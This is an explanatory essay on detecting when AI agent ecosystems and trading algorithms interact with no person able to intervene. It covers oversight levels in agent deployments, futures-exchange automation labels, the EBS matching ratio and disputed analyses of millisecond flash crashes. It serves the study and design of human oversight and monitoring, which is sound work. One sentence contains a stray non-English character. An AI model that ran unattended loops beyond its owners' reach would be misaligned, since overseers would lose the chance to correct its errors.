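# Detecting when AI agent ecosystems shift into machine-only interaction

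## What counts as a machine-only regime

Computer programs trade shares with one another, undercut one another's prices in online shops and reply to one another on social networks. In most of these settings, people start the programs, monitor them to some degree and switch off any that go wrong. But programs can also interact for a period with nobody in a position to step in, and the people responsible may not know that it has begun. Researchers in finance, network science, computer security and AI safety have looked for signatures of such periods, meaning statistical patterns that should differ depending on whether people are involved. Their measurements do not all detect the same thing, partly because "machine-only" has several meanings.

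### Agents and the people around them

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through software tools, often over many steps without a person approving each one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework commissioned by the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result returns to the model as input for the next plan. A language model that answers once and stops has no such loop, and the framework does not count it as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, adds that an agent must be able to make consequential decisions without continuous input from a user.

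An agent ecosystem is a set of AI agents with different owners that act on one another through a shared platform, market or network. The different owners matter because a company that runs every agent in a system can stop them all, but no single owner can do so when the agents belong to several organisations or meet on the open internet. Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents only, is one example. Procurement may become another. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Walmart has deployed negotiating agents from Pactum for contracts across thousands of suppliers. If a supplier also uses an agent, both sides of the negotiation are automated.

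Activity is human-mediated when people start, approve or can still interrupt the exchanges between machines. This definition is necessarily broad because nobody can approve every step of a long task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists several weaker forms of oversight, including approval at chosen checkpoints, monitoring while the agent runs, and review of actions in batches. Batch review is a borderline case because a person who reads the log each morning can change what happens that day but is too late to change what happened overnight.

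In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed its own traffic from late 2025 and early 2026. About 73% of the actions that agents took through tools appeared to have some form of human involvement. Among users of its coding agent, newcomers let every action run without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn runs from the moment the agent starts work until it stops). Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but an interruption only proves that somebody was watching at that moment. When nobody interrupted, the data cannot show whether the user was watching and satisfied or not watching at all.

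A machine-only regime is a period or timescale in which machines respond to machines and no person acts within the loop. The definition includes timescales because a market can be machine-only within any given millisecond even though traders steer it over a day.

### Composition, speed and causation

People who call a system machine-only may mean that most of its participants are machines, that the machines respond faster than people can intervene, or that machine actions are mainly caused by other machine actions. These conditions often occur together, which makes it easy to measure one and report another.

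An invented example shows how they differ. Two hospitals buy surgical gloves jointly, and each hospital's purchasing agent negotiates with the other's overnight, in a shared message channel, over how to split the cost.

- Composition alone. Only the two agents have accounts in the channel, but a buyer at each hospital is working late and types every offer, which the agent then passes on. One message goes out every twenty minutes. All the participants are machines, yet people cause each message and have plenty of time to stop the next.
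- Speed alone. Twenty night-shift employees use the channel too, and the agents do nothing except answer their questions, each within a fifth of a second. Nobody could stop an answer on its way out. Machines are still a small minority, and every answer has a person's question behind it.
- Causation alone. The same employees fill the channel with talk about deliveries and ignore the negotiation. The agents exchange a counter-offer every half hour, each one a reply to the last. Most accounts and most messages are human, and anyone could step in at leisure, but the negotiation runs from machine to machine until morning.

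In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave a group of AI agents email accounts, a chat server and their own virtual machines, and let twenty researchers try to break them. At one point several agents seemed to be caught in an endless exchange, and their owner panicked and took one of them down. It then emerged that every few messages a user had been prompting them to write more. The owner had inferred that the agents were driving the conversation because they were the ones talking to each other.

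In financial markets, the短 duration of a price jump is poor evidence of a feedback loop between machines. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) interpreted a change in the statistics of very brief price jumps as the start of an "all-machine phase", in which machines alone dictate prices. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) examined jumps of this kind and found that in at least 60% of them, the largest part of the price change came from a single market order, an instruction to trade at once at whatever price is available. One big order can move a price within milliseconds without a second machine reacting to it. Machines may still have reacted to one another in the remaining jumps, or in the rest of each price move. The 2012 paper noted that choosing between explanations might require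 data on who made which trade.

A feedback loop can also be slow. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes two Amazon sellers of an out-of-print biology text whose software set each seller's price based on the other's. Once a day, one seller's program set its price to 0.9983 times the competitor's, and some hours later the competitor's program set its own to 1.270589 times the new figure. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268, and ten rounds raised the more expensive copy from around $2.2 million, when Eisen's laboratory first saw it, to a peak of $23.7 million. The price dropped to $106.23 after somebody noticed, but the correction did not remove the loop. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reports a price of $237.19 a few days later.

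Of the three claims, the one about causation comes closest to the definition of a machine-only regime. Speed is one reason no person acts within a loop, but people may also be asleep, inattentive or barred from interfering. Composition is at best a hint that a regime is machine-only.

Causation is also the hardest of the three to define, because people create every agent and give it its goals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) illustrates where we might draw the line. Sixty-nine employees each told a Claude model, in an interview of under ten minutes, what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then bargained for them in a chat channel and struck 186 deals, worth a little over $4,000 in total. The rules barred the employees from intervening once trading had begun. The employees caused the market in the sense that they set its goals, but the immediate trigger for a given counter-offer was another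 agent's offer. Here, "caused" refers to that immediate trigger. A rough test is whether the action would have happened when it did without the earlier machine action.

### Human limits

Studies of fast markets use two human reaction times as yardsticks. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that the king is in checkmate, before making a move. In many areas of life, a person needs about 1,000 milliseconds to notice a danger signal and physically act on it. *To slow, or not to slow?* (Johnson, 2017) supports the one-second limit with a 1995 book on the psychology of chess players and a 2009 set of notes on reaction times in vehicles. Neither setting is much like a trading floor. Both numbers also describe one attentive person responding to a familiar cue, whereas a supervisor may have to read something, understand it and perhaps telephone a colleague. It seems best to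 treat them as lower bounds on the time a supervisor needs. A loop that completes in 50 milliseconds is too fast for a person to intervene, and one that takes five seconds may also be.

Most AI agents are far slower than trading algorithms. In OpenClaw, the open-source software that Shapira and colleagues used, a scheduler called the heartbeat wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default to go through a checklist. Reaction times are almost useless for judging such a system. The relevant limit is how often a person checks it, and hours may pass between checks.

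One way to compare fast and slow systems is to count the steps machines can take before a person could intervene. Let T be the time until a person next looks and is able to act, and τ the typical time between one machine action and the response to it. The number of unsupervised steps is then roughly T/τ. A market in which information updates every 2 milliseconds goes through 500 steps in the one second a person needs to act. The glove negotiation, at one message a minute over nine unattended hours, goes through 540. By this measure, both run about equally far before a person can correct them, although the negotiation is some 30,000 times slower.

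There is little evidence on T for ordinary users. In Anthropic's data, the median turn of the coding agent lasted about 45 seconds, and between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. These were interactive sessions, with a person presumably nearby, so they probably understate how long agents run unattended elsewhere. In a much longer case, Shapira and colleagues deliberately told two agents to keep responding to each other's messages, and the exchange lasted at least nine days. It used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or under 7,000 a day, so a detector that looked for speed or heavy traffic would have found little.

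### Reasons to want detection

People cannot correct an agent's mistake if they cannot intervene. In the office market, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, and he found out when the goods were exchanged. That mistake was harmless, but the same arrangement could commit a hospital to buying the wrong gloves for a year. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is backed by more than 30 countries, as finding that agent failures carry distinctive risks because humans have fewer opportunities to intervene.

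People can't always recognize a bad deal by checking the result afterwards, so it is worth knowing separately that no person was present when the machines made it. In parallel runs of its market, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model without telling them. The same broken bicycle went for $65 when the stronger model sold it and $38 when the weaker one did, yet participants rated the fairness of deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was the balanced middle. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found large disparities between models in the deals they obtained for users in simulated consumer markets.

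Another reason is that some safeguards depend on human behavior. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), in *Human-machine social systems*, reviewed research on groups of humans and machines and concluded that machines tend to be faster, more persistent and less adaptable than humans. A human bookseller would have stopped raising the price long before it reached a million dollars, so a shop run by humans hardly needs a rule against such prices. A hospital may likewise count on the other side's buyer to question an absurd order. That protection disappears without notice when the buyer hands the job to an agent.

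Testing each machine on its own is also not enough. The rule that set a price at 0.9983 times the competitor's looks like an ordinary discount, and the other seller's markup may have been sensible if that seller had no copy in stock and would need to buy one. Prices spiralled because the two factors multiplied to more than one. Tsvetkova and colleagues make the general point that the collective outcome of such systems cannot be deduced from the behaviour of their members. Responsibility is also hard to trace when many owners are involved, which is part of why *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring the network of interactions as well as the individual agents.

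### Three kinds of data

Detection relies on a record of events. An event is any dated occurrence recorded as a unit, such as a message, a trade or a price change. An analyst can also group smaller events into one, for example by counting a run of trades at falling prices as a single crash.

An event's size might be the percentage by which a price moved, and a distribution describes how often each size occurs. The distribution of adult heights falls off very fast, so nobody is four metres tall. In a power law, events of size x occur with a frequency proportional to x^(−α), where α is a constant. If α is 3, events twice as large are eight times rarer, whether the size doubles from 1 to 2 or from 100 to 200, so very large events remain possible. Sizes are often the easiest data to get because public price records contain them, but they are evidence about machine-only activity only if there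 is a theory of why machines should produce different sizes from people.

An analyst can also use the times of events to compute the gaps between one account's actions, or the delay between an action and the apparent response. These times are direct evidence of speed and, with more assumptions, of causation.

The remaining kind of data is who acted on whom. It can be drawn as an interaction graph, with a point for each participant and an arrow from the one who acts to the one acted upon. The glove negotiation would have two points, with an arrow in each direction. Events that involve only one participant produce no arrow. Johnson points out that exchanges record both trades, which join two parties, and quotes, which one party posts by itself. Agents also do much alone, such as editing their own files.

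A record can include the size, time and direction of every interaction without showing whether a given participant is a machine. Any claim about the composition of the participants needs that label, which has to come from another source.

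## Counting machine-to-machine exchanges when each side is labelled

Some futures exchanges, where traders agree to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, require traders to label their orders as manual or automated. Since June 2011, every order sent to Globex, the electronic platform of the Chicago exchange operator CME Group, has had to include this label in a field called Tag 1028. Because each trade joins two orders, anyone with the exchange's records can count the trades that had a machine on both sides, without guessing from speed or size which orders were automated.

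### What the label covers

CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator* (2020) defines a manual order as one that an individual enters directly, typically with a keyboard, mouse or touch screen, and that goes in full to the matching engine (the program that pairs buyers with sellers) as soon as they submit it. It defines automated orders as those "generated and/or routed without human intervention".

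Because of the words "and/or routed", the automated label covers a good deal of human trading. Suppose a pension fund manager decides to sell 5,000 contracts, types in the order, and leaves an execution algorithm to sell them in small pieces to avoid depressing the price. CME Group counts every piece as automated, because the algorithm generates the entries. If the buyer works the same way, the trade is labelled automated on both sides, even though two people decided to make it. The label can also miss machine decisions, since an order that a program worked out counts as manual if a trader types it in. A count of labelled trades therefore measures the mix of manual and automated orders. It doesn't show what immediately triggered an automated order, which might be another machine's order, a clock or a person's instruction.

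The accuracy of the labels depends mostly on the traders. CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator (FIX Tag 1028)* (2012) warned that a wrong mark could lead to disciplinary action. It also told clearing firms, which guarantee their customers' trades, to verify that customers filled in the field correctly. Under the specification in CME Group's *Point of Order Origination*, the platform rejects a message with an invalid value in the field. It accepts a valid but untrue value, which an audit then has to find. The rival operator ICE automatically marks as manual anything a person submits through its own web or mobile screens, according to its *IFUS Tag 1028 FAQ*.

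### Counts from futures markets

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, has used CME's transaction records to track automation since 2012. The third paper in the series, *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019), reports that between November 2016 and October 2018 automated orders made up 84.4% of volume in foreign exchange futures, 73.7% in equities, 71.2% in interest rates, 67.6% in metals, 66.5% in energy and 55.5% in agriculture. All six shares were higher than in the previous two years, and metals rose most, from 54.1%.

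These percentages count the two sides of each trade separately, so the share of trades with machines on both sides is lower. In corn futures, automated orders supplied 52.5% of the volume, but only 29.0% had machines on both sides. In another 46.9%, a machine traded with a person. The table gives the split for six other contracts, as percentages of each contract's volume. Each cell shows the figure for November 2014 to October 2016, followed by the figure for the next two years. The small remainders are mostly trades people arranged off the electronic platform.

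| Contract | Both sides automated | One side automated | Neither side automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro | 66.3 → 69.4 | 28.0 → 25.1 | 5.1 → 4.6 |
| E-mini Nasdaq 100 | 60.1 → 54.4 | 33.9 → 39.1 | 5.2 → 5.8 |
| E-mini S&P 500 | 50.6 → 55.3 | 39.3 → 35.1 | 9.9 → 8.9 |
| 10-year Treasury note | 48.0 → 54.9 | 39.7 → 35.5 | 8.7 → 6.4 |
| Crude oil | 38.1 → 49.9 | 44.5 → 39.0 | 14.2 → 9.0 |
| Live cattle | 22.1 → 37.0 | 47.9 → 46.7 | 27.5 → 16.0 |

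Haynes and Roberts infer that most of the growth in the first column came from manual traders switching to automated systems or from already-automated firms trading more.

The growth was uneven. In the Nasdaq contract, part of the volume moved from machine-machine trades to mixed ones during the first half of 2017 and stayed there, even though the contract became busier. For the S&P 500 and crude oil, the daily share of trades with machines on both sides fell significantly within the later period, while the mixed and fully manual shares rose. The two-year averages for machine-machine trades still went up, so the fall must have started from a high level. Haynes and Roberts leave its cause to future study. Someone comparing only the two-year averages for crude oil would have concluded that trading between machines was expanding, even though the daily series showed it declining in 2018.

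Part of the daily movement in the automated share is routine. Futures expire, and a trader who wants to keep a position has to replace it with a later contract. Manual trading increases when traders do this, so the share dips on a predictable schedule and then recovers. An alarm with a fixed threshold might go off after every expiry.

More automation did not always mean a faster market either. Haynes and Roberts measured how long a posted order waited before somebody traded against it. In the 10-year Treasury note, the automated share of volume rose from 67.9% to 72.7%. Orders that waited less than 100 milliseconds grew from about 14% to 17% of the posted volume that found a counterparty, but those that waited over a minute grew too, from about 35% to 40%. Across all the contracts the authors call the results on speed mixed. The measure also depends on both parties: if a person posts an order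 and a machine accepts it 50 milliseconds later, the trade looks fast although one side is human. (Response times in trading need a closer treatment of their own.)

### The matching ratio

Trades between machines become more common as machines make up more of the market. If machines post 40% of the orders and accept 40% of them, chance alone will put machines on both sides of 16% of trades. To tell whether machines are trading with one another unusually often, we therefore need to compare the number of such trades with the number expected from random pairing.

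*Rise of the Machines*, a 2009 Federal Reserve working paper by Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, made the comparison for currencies. It used data from EBS, an electronic platform where banks trade currencies with one another and hedge funds can trade under a bank's sponsorship. Computers could connect only with EBS's approval, and EBS recorded whether each instruction came from a keyboard or a computer, so the label did not depend on the trader's honesty. The data covered trading volume for every minute of 2006 and 2007 in the euro-dollar, dollar-yen and euro-yen pairs.

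In each trade, one party (the maker) has posted a price and the other (the taker) accepts it. Write H for a human and C for a computer, with the maker first. The four kinds of trade are then HH, HC, CH and CC, and HC means that a computer accepted a human's price. Let a be the share of making that computers do, and b their share of taking. If makers and takers meet at random, the expected shares of volume are

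- HH = (1 − a)(1 − b)
- HC = (1 − a)b
- CH = a(1 − b)
- CC = ab

Multiplying the two mixed shares gives HC × CH = ab(1 − a)(1 − b). Multiplying the other two gives the same four factors in a different order. The matching ratio

R = (HC × CH) / (HH × CC)

therefore equals 1 under random pairing, whatever the values of a and b. Computers can be scarce or common, and can prefer taking to making, without moving it.

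Chaboud and colleagues define the ratio R as HC/CC divided by HH/CH. HC/CC is the amount computers take from humans for each unit they take from other computers. HH/CH is the amount humans take from other humans for each unit they take from computers. If nobody's choice of price depends on who posted it, computers and humans draw from the same pool and the two fractions are equal. Random pairing is a sensible baseline on EBS because the matching engine there did not distinguish between humans and computers.

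R is sensitive to small changes in the counts. Suppose that out of 100 trades, 36 are HH, 24 HC, 24 CH and 16 CC. Computers do 40% of the making and 40% of the taking, and R = (24 × 24)/(36 × 16) = 1. With three fewer CC trades and the same 40% shares, the counts become 33, 27, 27 and 13, and R rises to (27 × 27)/(33 × 13), or about 1.7.

### Machines that avoid each other

On EBS, R averaged 1.45 in euro-dollar, 1.26 in dollar-yen and 1.69 in euro-yen. Over 498 trading days, it never fell below 1 in euro-dollar, and it fell below 1 on only 15 days in dollar-yen and 4 in euro-yen. In a 2012 revision with data going back to October 2003, Chaboud and colleagues again found R above 1 on more than 95% of days. The effect was small in volume terms. In euro-dollar in the autumn of 2007, computers made 30.8% of the volume and took 31.4%, and they were on both sides of 8.3% of it, compared with the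 9.7% expected from random pairing.

The paper concludes that the algorithms resembled one another more than the human traders did. If every computer ran the same program at the same speed, they would all want to buy at the same moment, none would be selling, and CC would be zero. Computers with similar strategies therefore end up trading with people. The paper treats this as a possible warning of crowding, in which many participants adopt the same strategy at once.

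On August 16, 2007, for example, the yen rose sharply against the dollar at around 6 a.m. and again at noon, New York time. During both moves, computers as a group sold dollars aggressively, mainly to humans. Human takers traded more in total, but their purchases and sales of dollars nearly cancelled out. Observers at the time attributed the moves to hedge funds and banks hurrying to close carry trades, in which an investor borrows a low-interest currency such as the yen to buy one that pays more. Chaboud and colleagues caution that this was one episode, and that the yen had risen by about 7% in a single day in October 1998, before EBS admitted computers. Still, computers drove the price that morning while dealing mostly with people, so a monitor that tracked only trades between computers would have missed most of the trades that moved the price.

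Speed, as well as resemblance, may help explain a high R. In euro-yen, where R was highest, many computers practised triangular arbitrage, which means profiting when the euro-yen rate is briefly out of line with the rate implied by euro-dollar and dollar-yen. The profit comes from accepting an outdated price, and a human is more likely than a computer to have left one on the screen. Computers with quite different strategies could therefore still trade disproportionately with people. The 2012 revision found that computers removed arbitrage opportunities mainly by acting quickly on prices that humans had posted. That fits the speed explanation, but it also fits resemblance, because computers that spot the same opportunity want the same trade.

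### Segregation and the problem of pooling

If machines deal mainly among themselves, R falls below 1. In the invented market, counts of 42, 18, 18 and 22 again give machines 40% of each role, but R is now about 0.35. A low R is the pattern to look for when detecting machine-only activity. However, machines can be both similar and segregated, and similarity raises R while segregation lowers it.

They can cancel exactly. Suppose the original 36, 24, 24 and 16 are percentages for a whole day with two sessions of equal volume. In the morning, computers do half the trading and the percentages are 24, 26, 26 and 24, which gives an R of 1.17. In the afternoon, they do 30% and the percentages are 48, 22, 22 and 8, which gives 1.26. Computers avoid one another in both sessions, but they also trade more in the morning, when other computers do too, so R for the whole day is exactly 1. An analyst with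 only the daily totals would conclude that pairing was random.

The EBS figures show signs of the same effect. Computing R from the average shares for 2006 and 2007 in euro-dollar gives 1.20, well below the average of 1.45 for individual days. Computers were rare at the start of those two years and common at the end, so pooling the days makes computers look more segregated than they were on a typical day. For September to November 2007, when the computers' share was fairly stable, the two methods give 1.35 and 1.37.

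Pooling could cause an even larger distortion in futures. Haynes and Roberts do not separate makers from takers, so their tables give only an upper limit on R. For a given total M of mixed trades, HC × CH is largest when each is M/2, so R is at most M²/(4 × HH × CC). For euro futures in 2016–18, this limit is 0.49, which looks like strong segregation but is weak evidence of it, because combining two kinds of trading could have produced much of the effect. An outright trade involves one expiry date, while a spread trade typically buys one expiry date and sells another. Machines dominate the outrights, and people do most of the spreads. When calculated separately, the limit is about 1.4 for outrights and 1.5 for spreads, though the true values may also be below 1.

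Computing R over shorter periods and narrower categories would help, but it can leave too few trades to count. In the longer EBS sample, about 70% of the minutes in euro-dollar contained no trade between computers, so R's denominator was zero and R was undefined. Chaboud and colleagues note that excluding those minutes biases the average downwards, since R is large when CC is close to zero. They partly corrected the bias by approximating the missing values, and R stayed above 1. Computing R daily removes most of the bias, but a daily figure can't reveal a five-minute machine-only period.

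R is also undefined if people leave a market entirely, because HH, HC and CH are then all zero and R becomes zero divided by zero. The share of CC trades, which would be 100%, is a better measure in that case. R is more useful for detecting whether machines have begun to form a separate trading group while people are still present.

### More recent labelled data

Public data for repeating these calculations are scarce. The CFTC's published split of trades by pair appears to stop in October 2018, before AI agents in the present sense existed. The labels have since spread. ICE requires Tag 1028 on its US futures exchange and, according to ICE's *TAG 1028 Endex FAQ*, on its European energy exchange. Exchanges and regulators should therefore have the data for a newer count, but comparable data are not known to exist for most places where AI agents interact.

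*The Evolution of Price Discovery in an Electronic Market* (Chaboud, Hjalmarsson and Zikes, 2020) uses ten years of EBS data on manual and automated trading to study whose orders bring new information into prices. The contribution of market orders fell sharply over the decade, mainly because that of manual trading declined. The contribution of market orders from algorithmic and high-frequency traders stayed fairly constant, and that of limit orders, which name a price and can wait, increased. This suggests that people were losing influence over prices on the platform, which a count of trades alone would not show.

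### No general rise in volatility

The 2009 paper did not find the larger price swings one might expect from more computer trading if computers trade alike. Days with an unusually high share of computer trading were hardly more volatile than others, and none of the ten most volatile days in any currency pair was among the ten days with the highest computer share relative to its trend.

Such a comparison can mislead, because volatility may itself raise or lower the amount of computer trading. To account for this, Chaboud and colleagues used the proportion of trading floors equipped for computer trading. This proportion affects how much computers trade, but it cannot respond to one day's volatility because equipping a floor takes months. In this analysis, more computer trading went with slightly lower volatility, although most of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero.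 A typical month's growth in the computer share of euro-dollar trading, 1.5 percentage points, would have reduced annualised volatility from 6.82% to about 6.72%.

Those tests concern the amount of computer trading. The 2012 revision also examined how similar the algorithms were, with mixed results. Greater similarity went with fewer arbitrage opportunities, which is good for a market. It also went with more correlation between successive price changes, a sign of less efficient prices, but that result was not statistically significant. In the version published in 2014, Chaboud and colleagues conclude that the correlation between algorithms does not appear to harm market quality, "at least not on average". An average over several years does not rule out mornings like that of 16 August.

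The pattern is similar in futures markets. A staff study of 30 contracts from 2013 to 2018, announced by the CFTC (2019), found that automation increased every year but the volatility of end-of-day prices did not follow the same trend. But end-of-day prices would not show a crash that began and reversed within a second.

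## The sizes of extreme events below human reaction time

Price records that time each trade to a fraction of a second show crashes that brief. On November 4, 2009, shares in the bond insurer Ambac fell 14% in 25 milliseconds, through twenty successive downward steps. Eleven months later, shares in the computer maker Super Micro rose 26%, also in 25 milliseconds. Researchers can buy such records, but the records don't identify who traded. Johnson and colleagues tried to get around this by studying the sizes of the events. They argued that the distribution of sizes changes at about the speed where people can no longer react, and they interpreted this change as a shift to an all-machine phase.

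### 18,520 events

The definition of these events came from Nanex, a US data company whose founder, Eric Hunsader, was one of Johnson's co-authors. According to *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, Nanex discovered them while investigating the much larger Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, and named them "mini flash crashes" in a blog post. Several later papers call them ultrafast extreme events. In a crash, the price must tick down at least ten times before it ticks up and fall by more than 0.8%, all in under 1.5 seconds. Upward events, or spikes, are defined the same way with the directions reversed.

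Johnson and colleagues searched the prices of many US stocks from January 2006 to February 2011 and found 18,520 such events, about 15 per trading day. Most were very short, with roughly ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as 900 to 1,000. The ten stocks with the most events all belonged to financial institutions. Johnson's team suggests a link with the banking crisis of those years and compares the events to the tiny cracks that can precede a break in an aircraft's fuselage. The journal *Scientific Reports* published a version of the paper in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.

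### Fitting and testing a power law

The argument depends on whether the sizes follow a power law. Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman published what has become the standard way to check this in 2009. The analyst first chooses a minimum size, x_min, because real data rarely follow a power law all the way down to the smallest values. For n events of sizes x₁ to xₙ above that minimum, the best estimate of the exponent is

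α = 1 + n / [ln(x₁/x_min) + … + ln(xₙ/x_min)]

Suppose five crashes measure 0.9%, 1.0%, 1.2%, 1.6% and 3.2%, and the minimum is 0.8%. The five logarithms add up to about 2.83, so α is 1 + 5/2.83, or about 2.8.

This formula produces an exponent for any data, even data that look nothing like a power law, so the fit needs a separate test. At each size, the analyst compares the share of real events up to that size with the share the fitted curve predicts, and records the largest gap. The analyst then generates thousands of artificial samples from the fitted power law, each with as many events as the real data, and measures their gaps in the same way. The p value is the fraction of artificial samples with a larger gap than the real data. If p is 0.02, only 2% of the artificial samples fit worse than the real data. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman suggest rejecting the power law when p is 0.1 or less.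 They also warn that a small sample can pass the test even if it came from another distribution.

Johnson and colleagues fit a power law to the sizes of all events that lasted at least a given time τ, treating crashes and spikes separately, and report the exponent and p value for each fit. With τ above one second, p was close to 1, which they took as strong support for a power law. As they lowered τ and included shorter events, the fit broke down. They place the transition at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes.

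These numbers roughly match the reaction times of the chess grandmaster and the ordinary person. Johnson and colleagues explain the difference by noting that most investors own shares and lose money when prices fall, so they respond to a crash as fast as they can, while a sudden rise is less urgent. They attribute the missing power law at short durations to many machines using the same few simple strategies, and support this with a theoretical model.

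### Sample size and the choice of cut-off

The sample grows as τ falls. The paper does not give the number of events at each threshold, but the ten-to-one ratio allows a rough estimate. If the number of events fell exponentially with duration at that rate, about 4% of them, or some 800, would have lasted more than a second. That would be about 400 crashes and 400 spikes, compared with over 9,000 of each in the full data.

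The difference matters because small samples stray further from the true curve by chance. As a rule of thumb, the test rejects a power law when the largest gap exceeds about 1/√n, which is five percentage points for 400 events and one point for 9,000. If the sizes of crashes departed from a power law by three percentage points at every duration, the longest events would usually pass the test and the full set would fail it. On the same rough estimate of the counts, the fit would start to fail at a τ of around 700 milliseconds, even though the market does not change there.

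This does not prove that sample size produced the transition. Crashes and spikes were about equally common, so sample size alone would make both fits fail at about the same duration. However, the sizes of crashes and spikes may also differ in shape, if only because they are percentages, and a 21% fall undoes a 26% rise. Johnson and colleagues add that other statistical measures show the same transition, which would support their case if those measures depend less on the number of events. Fitting random samples of the short events, each as small as the set of long ones, would test this directly. If those fits still failed, sample size could not be the reason.

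A p value near 1 also supports a power law no more strongly than a value of 0.5, because p is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 when the data come from a power law. High p values at many thresholds add little support, because the sample for each threshold contains all the events in the samples for higher thresholds. A single chance set of long events could therefore keep p high over the whole range.

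The rule that selects the events can also distort the distribution, because it requires ten ticks as well as a 0.8% change. A fixed 0.8% cut-off alone would not distort it, since the upper part of a power law is still a power law with the same exponent. But US shares mostly trade in steps of one cent, so ten ticks are a larger percentage of a cheap share's price. Ambac's 14% fall was a drop of 22 cents from about $1.57, and ten one-cent steps would already have been a fall of more than 6%. For a $100 share, ten such steps come to 0.1%, so the 0.8% condition sets the minimum size. Cheap and expensive shares therefore have different minimum sizes, and pooling them can bend the distribution even if each share follows a power law. If cheap shares are more common among the short events than among the long ones, the bend would change with τ.

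The comparison group is also a problem. Every event in the data lasted less than 1.5 seconds, so the supposedly human-influenced ones lasted between 1 and 1.5 seconds. To affect such an event, a person who needs a full second to react would have to notice the move almost as soon as it began and place an order in the last few hundred milliseconds. People might do that occasionally, but it's hard to see how they could shape the whole distribution.

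### One order in a thin market

A simpler explanation starts from the order book, the list of limit orders waiting at an exchange. Suppose an exchange has 100 shares on offer at each of eleven prices, from $50.00 to $50.50 in five-cent steps. If someone sends a single order to buy 1,100 shares, the exchange fills it from the cheapest offer upwards, so the price ticks up ten times and rises by 1%, perhaps within a millisecond. This meets the definition of an ultrafast extreme event, even though the buyer may have been a person who clicked a button once.

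Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, argued that US regulation makes such sweeps more likely. A given share trades on many exchanges, and a rule requires each exchange to respect the best price displayed on the others, but not the offers queued behind it. A trader can also use an intermarket sweep order, which tells an exchange to trade immediately because the trader has taken responsibility for buying the best offers elsewhere. In the example, a second exchange might have 100 shares on offer at $50.00 and another 5,000 at $50.05. Once the trader has bought the 100, the rest of the order can push the price up to $50.50 on the first exchange while the 5,000 cheaper shares go unsold.

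Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 events from September to November 2008 and May 2010, the months with the most events. These made up 27.75% of the number reported for 2006 to 2011. They classed an event as started by sweep orders if all its trades were marked as sweep orders, apart from any opening trades within the best prices of the previous second. 67.85% of events met this test. Another 4.64% began when an exchange forwarded part of an order to comply with the rule, and 27.51% fitted neither type. In one case, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds and immediately returned to their earlier level. All but the first of the 58 trades in the fall were marked as sweep orders.

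Johnson and colleagues had doubted that a faulty regulation for crashes, such as the uptick rule, caused the extreme events, because spikes were as frequent as crashes. The uptick rule restricts betting against a share while its price is falling. The argument from frequency does not apply to the rule Golub and colleagues blame, which covers buying and selling equally.

The marks show what type of order was used, but not how many traders sent one. The events in this sample lasted 413 milliseconds on average, while the fastest exchange of the time responded to an order in under 90 microseconds, so the longer events may well contain several orders from different traders. The timestamps were precise only to 25 milliseconds, which makes the sequence of trades hard to reconstruct. If the shortest events are mostly single sweeps and the longer ones are mostly bursts of several orders, sizes could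 change with duration for a reason unrelated to human reaction times.

Braun and colleagues looked for single orders more directly by measuring the biggest jump in the best available price during each of 5,529 events among the large companies of the S&P 500 in 2007 and 2008. Their figure of 60% is the share of spikes in which one jump moved the price by at least 0.5%. The share for crashes was 57%. One jump was enough to meet the full 0.8% condition, without a chain of reactions, in 40% of crashes and 45% of spikes.

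Braun and colleagues assume that each jump came from a market order. The best price can also jump because somebody cancels the order that was offering it, and the two cases are hard to tell apart because the timestamps are precise only to one second. They also call an order "large" if it moved the price a lot, however few shares it was for. The state of the order book may therefore matter more than the order. Goldman Sachs, whose book had many price levels with no orders, had 124 events in 2008, while Apple, whose book was densely filled, had nine. Thin books during the crisis would also explain why banks topped Johnson's list, without assuming a hidden link between millisecond crashes and the failure of the financial system.

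Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) extended this work to 2014 and 2021 in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, using much finer timestamps and 100 heavily traded stocks in each year. They found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, a common sign of a thin market, tended to widen before an event began. The biggest jumps also coincided with small trading volumes, which is evidence against unusually big orders being the main cause. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that traders typically first cancel limit orders, leaving gaps in the order book, and an ordinary market order then triggers the event.

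Henrichs and colleagues also describe their findings as independent of who trades in the market. Algorithms accounted for 92% of US share volume by 2019, according to a textbook estimate they cite, yet events in 2021 looked much like those of 2007 and 2008. This counts against using the events as a signature, since we can't use a measurement that barely changes as machines take over to determine when they did. But Henrichs and colleagues had no trader labels either, so they could not observe how machines behaved during the events. Programs that post prices may have cancelled their orders because they detected other programs trading, in which case machines responding to other machines would have caused the thin liquidity.

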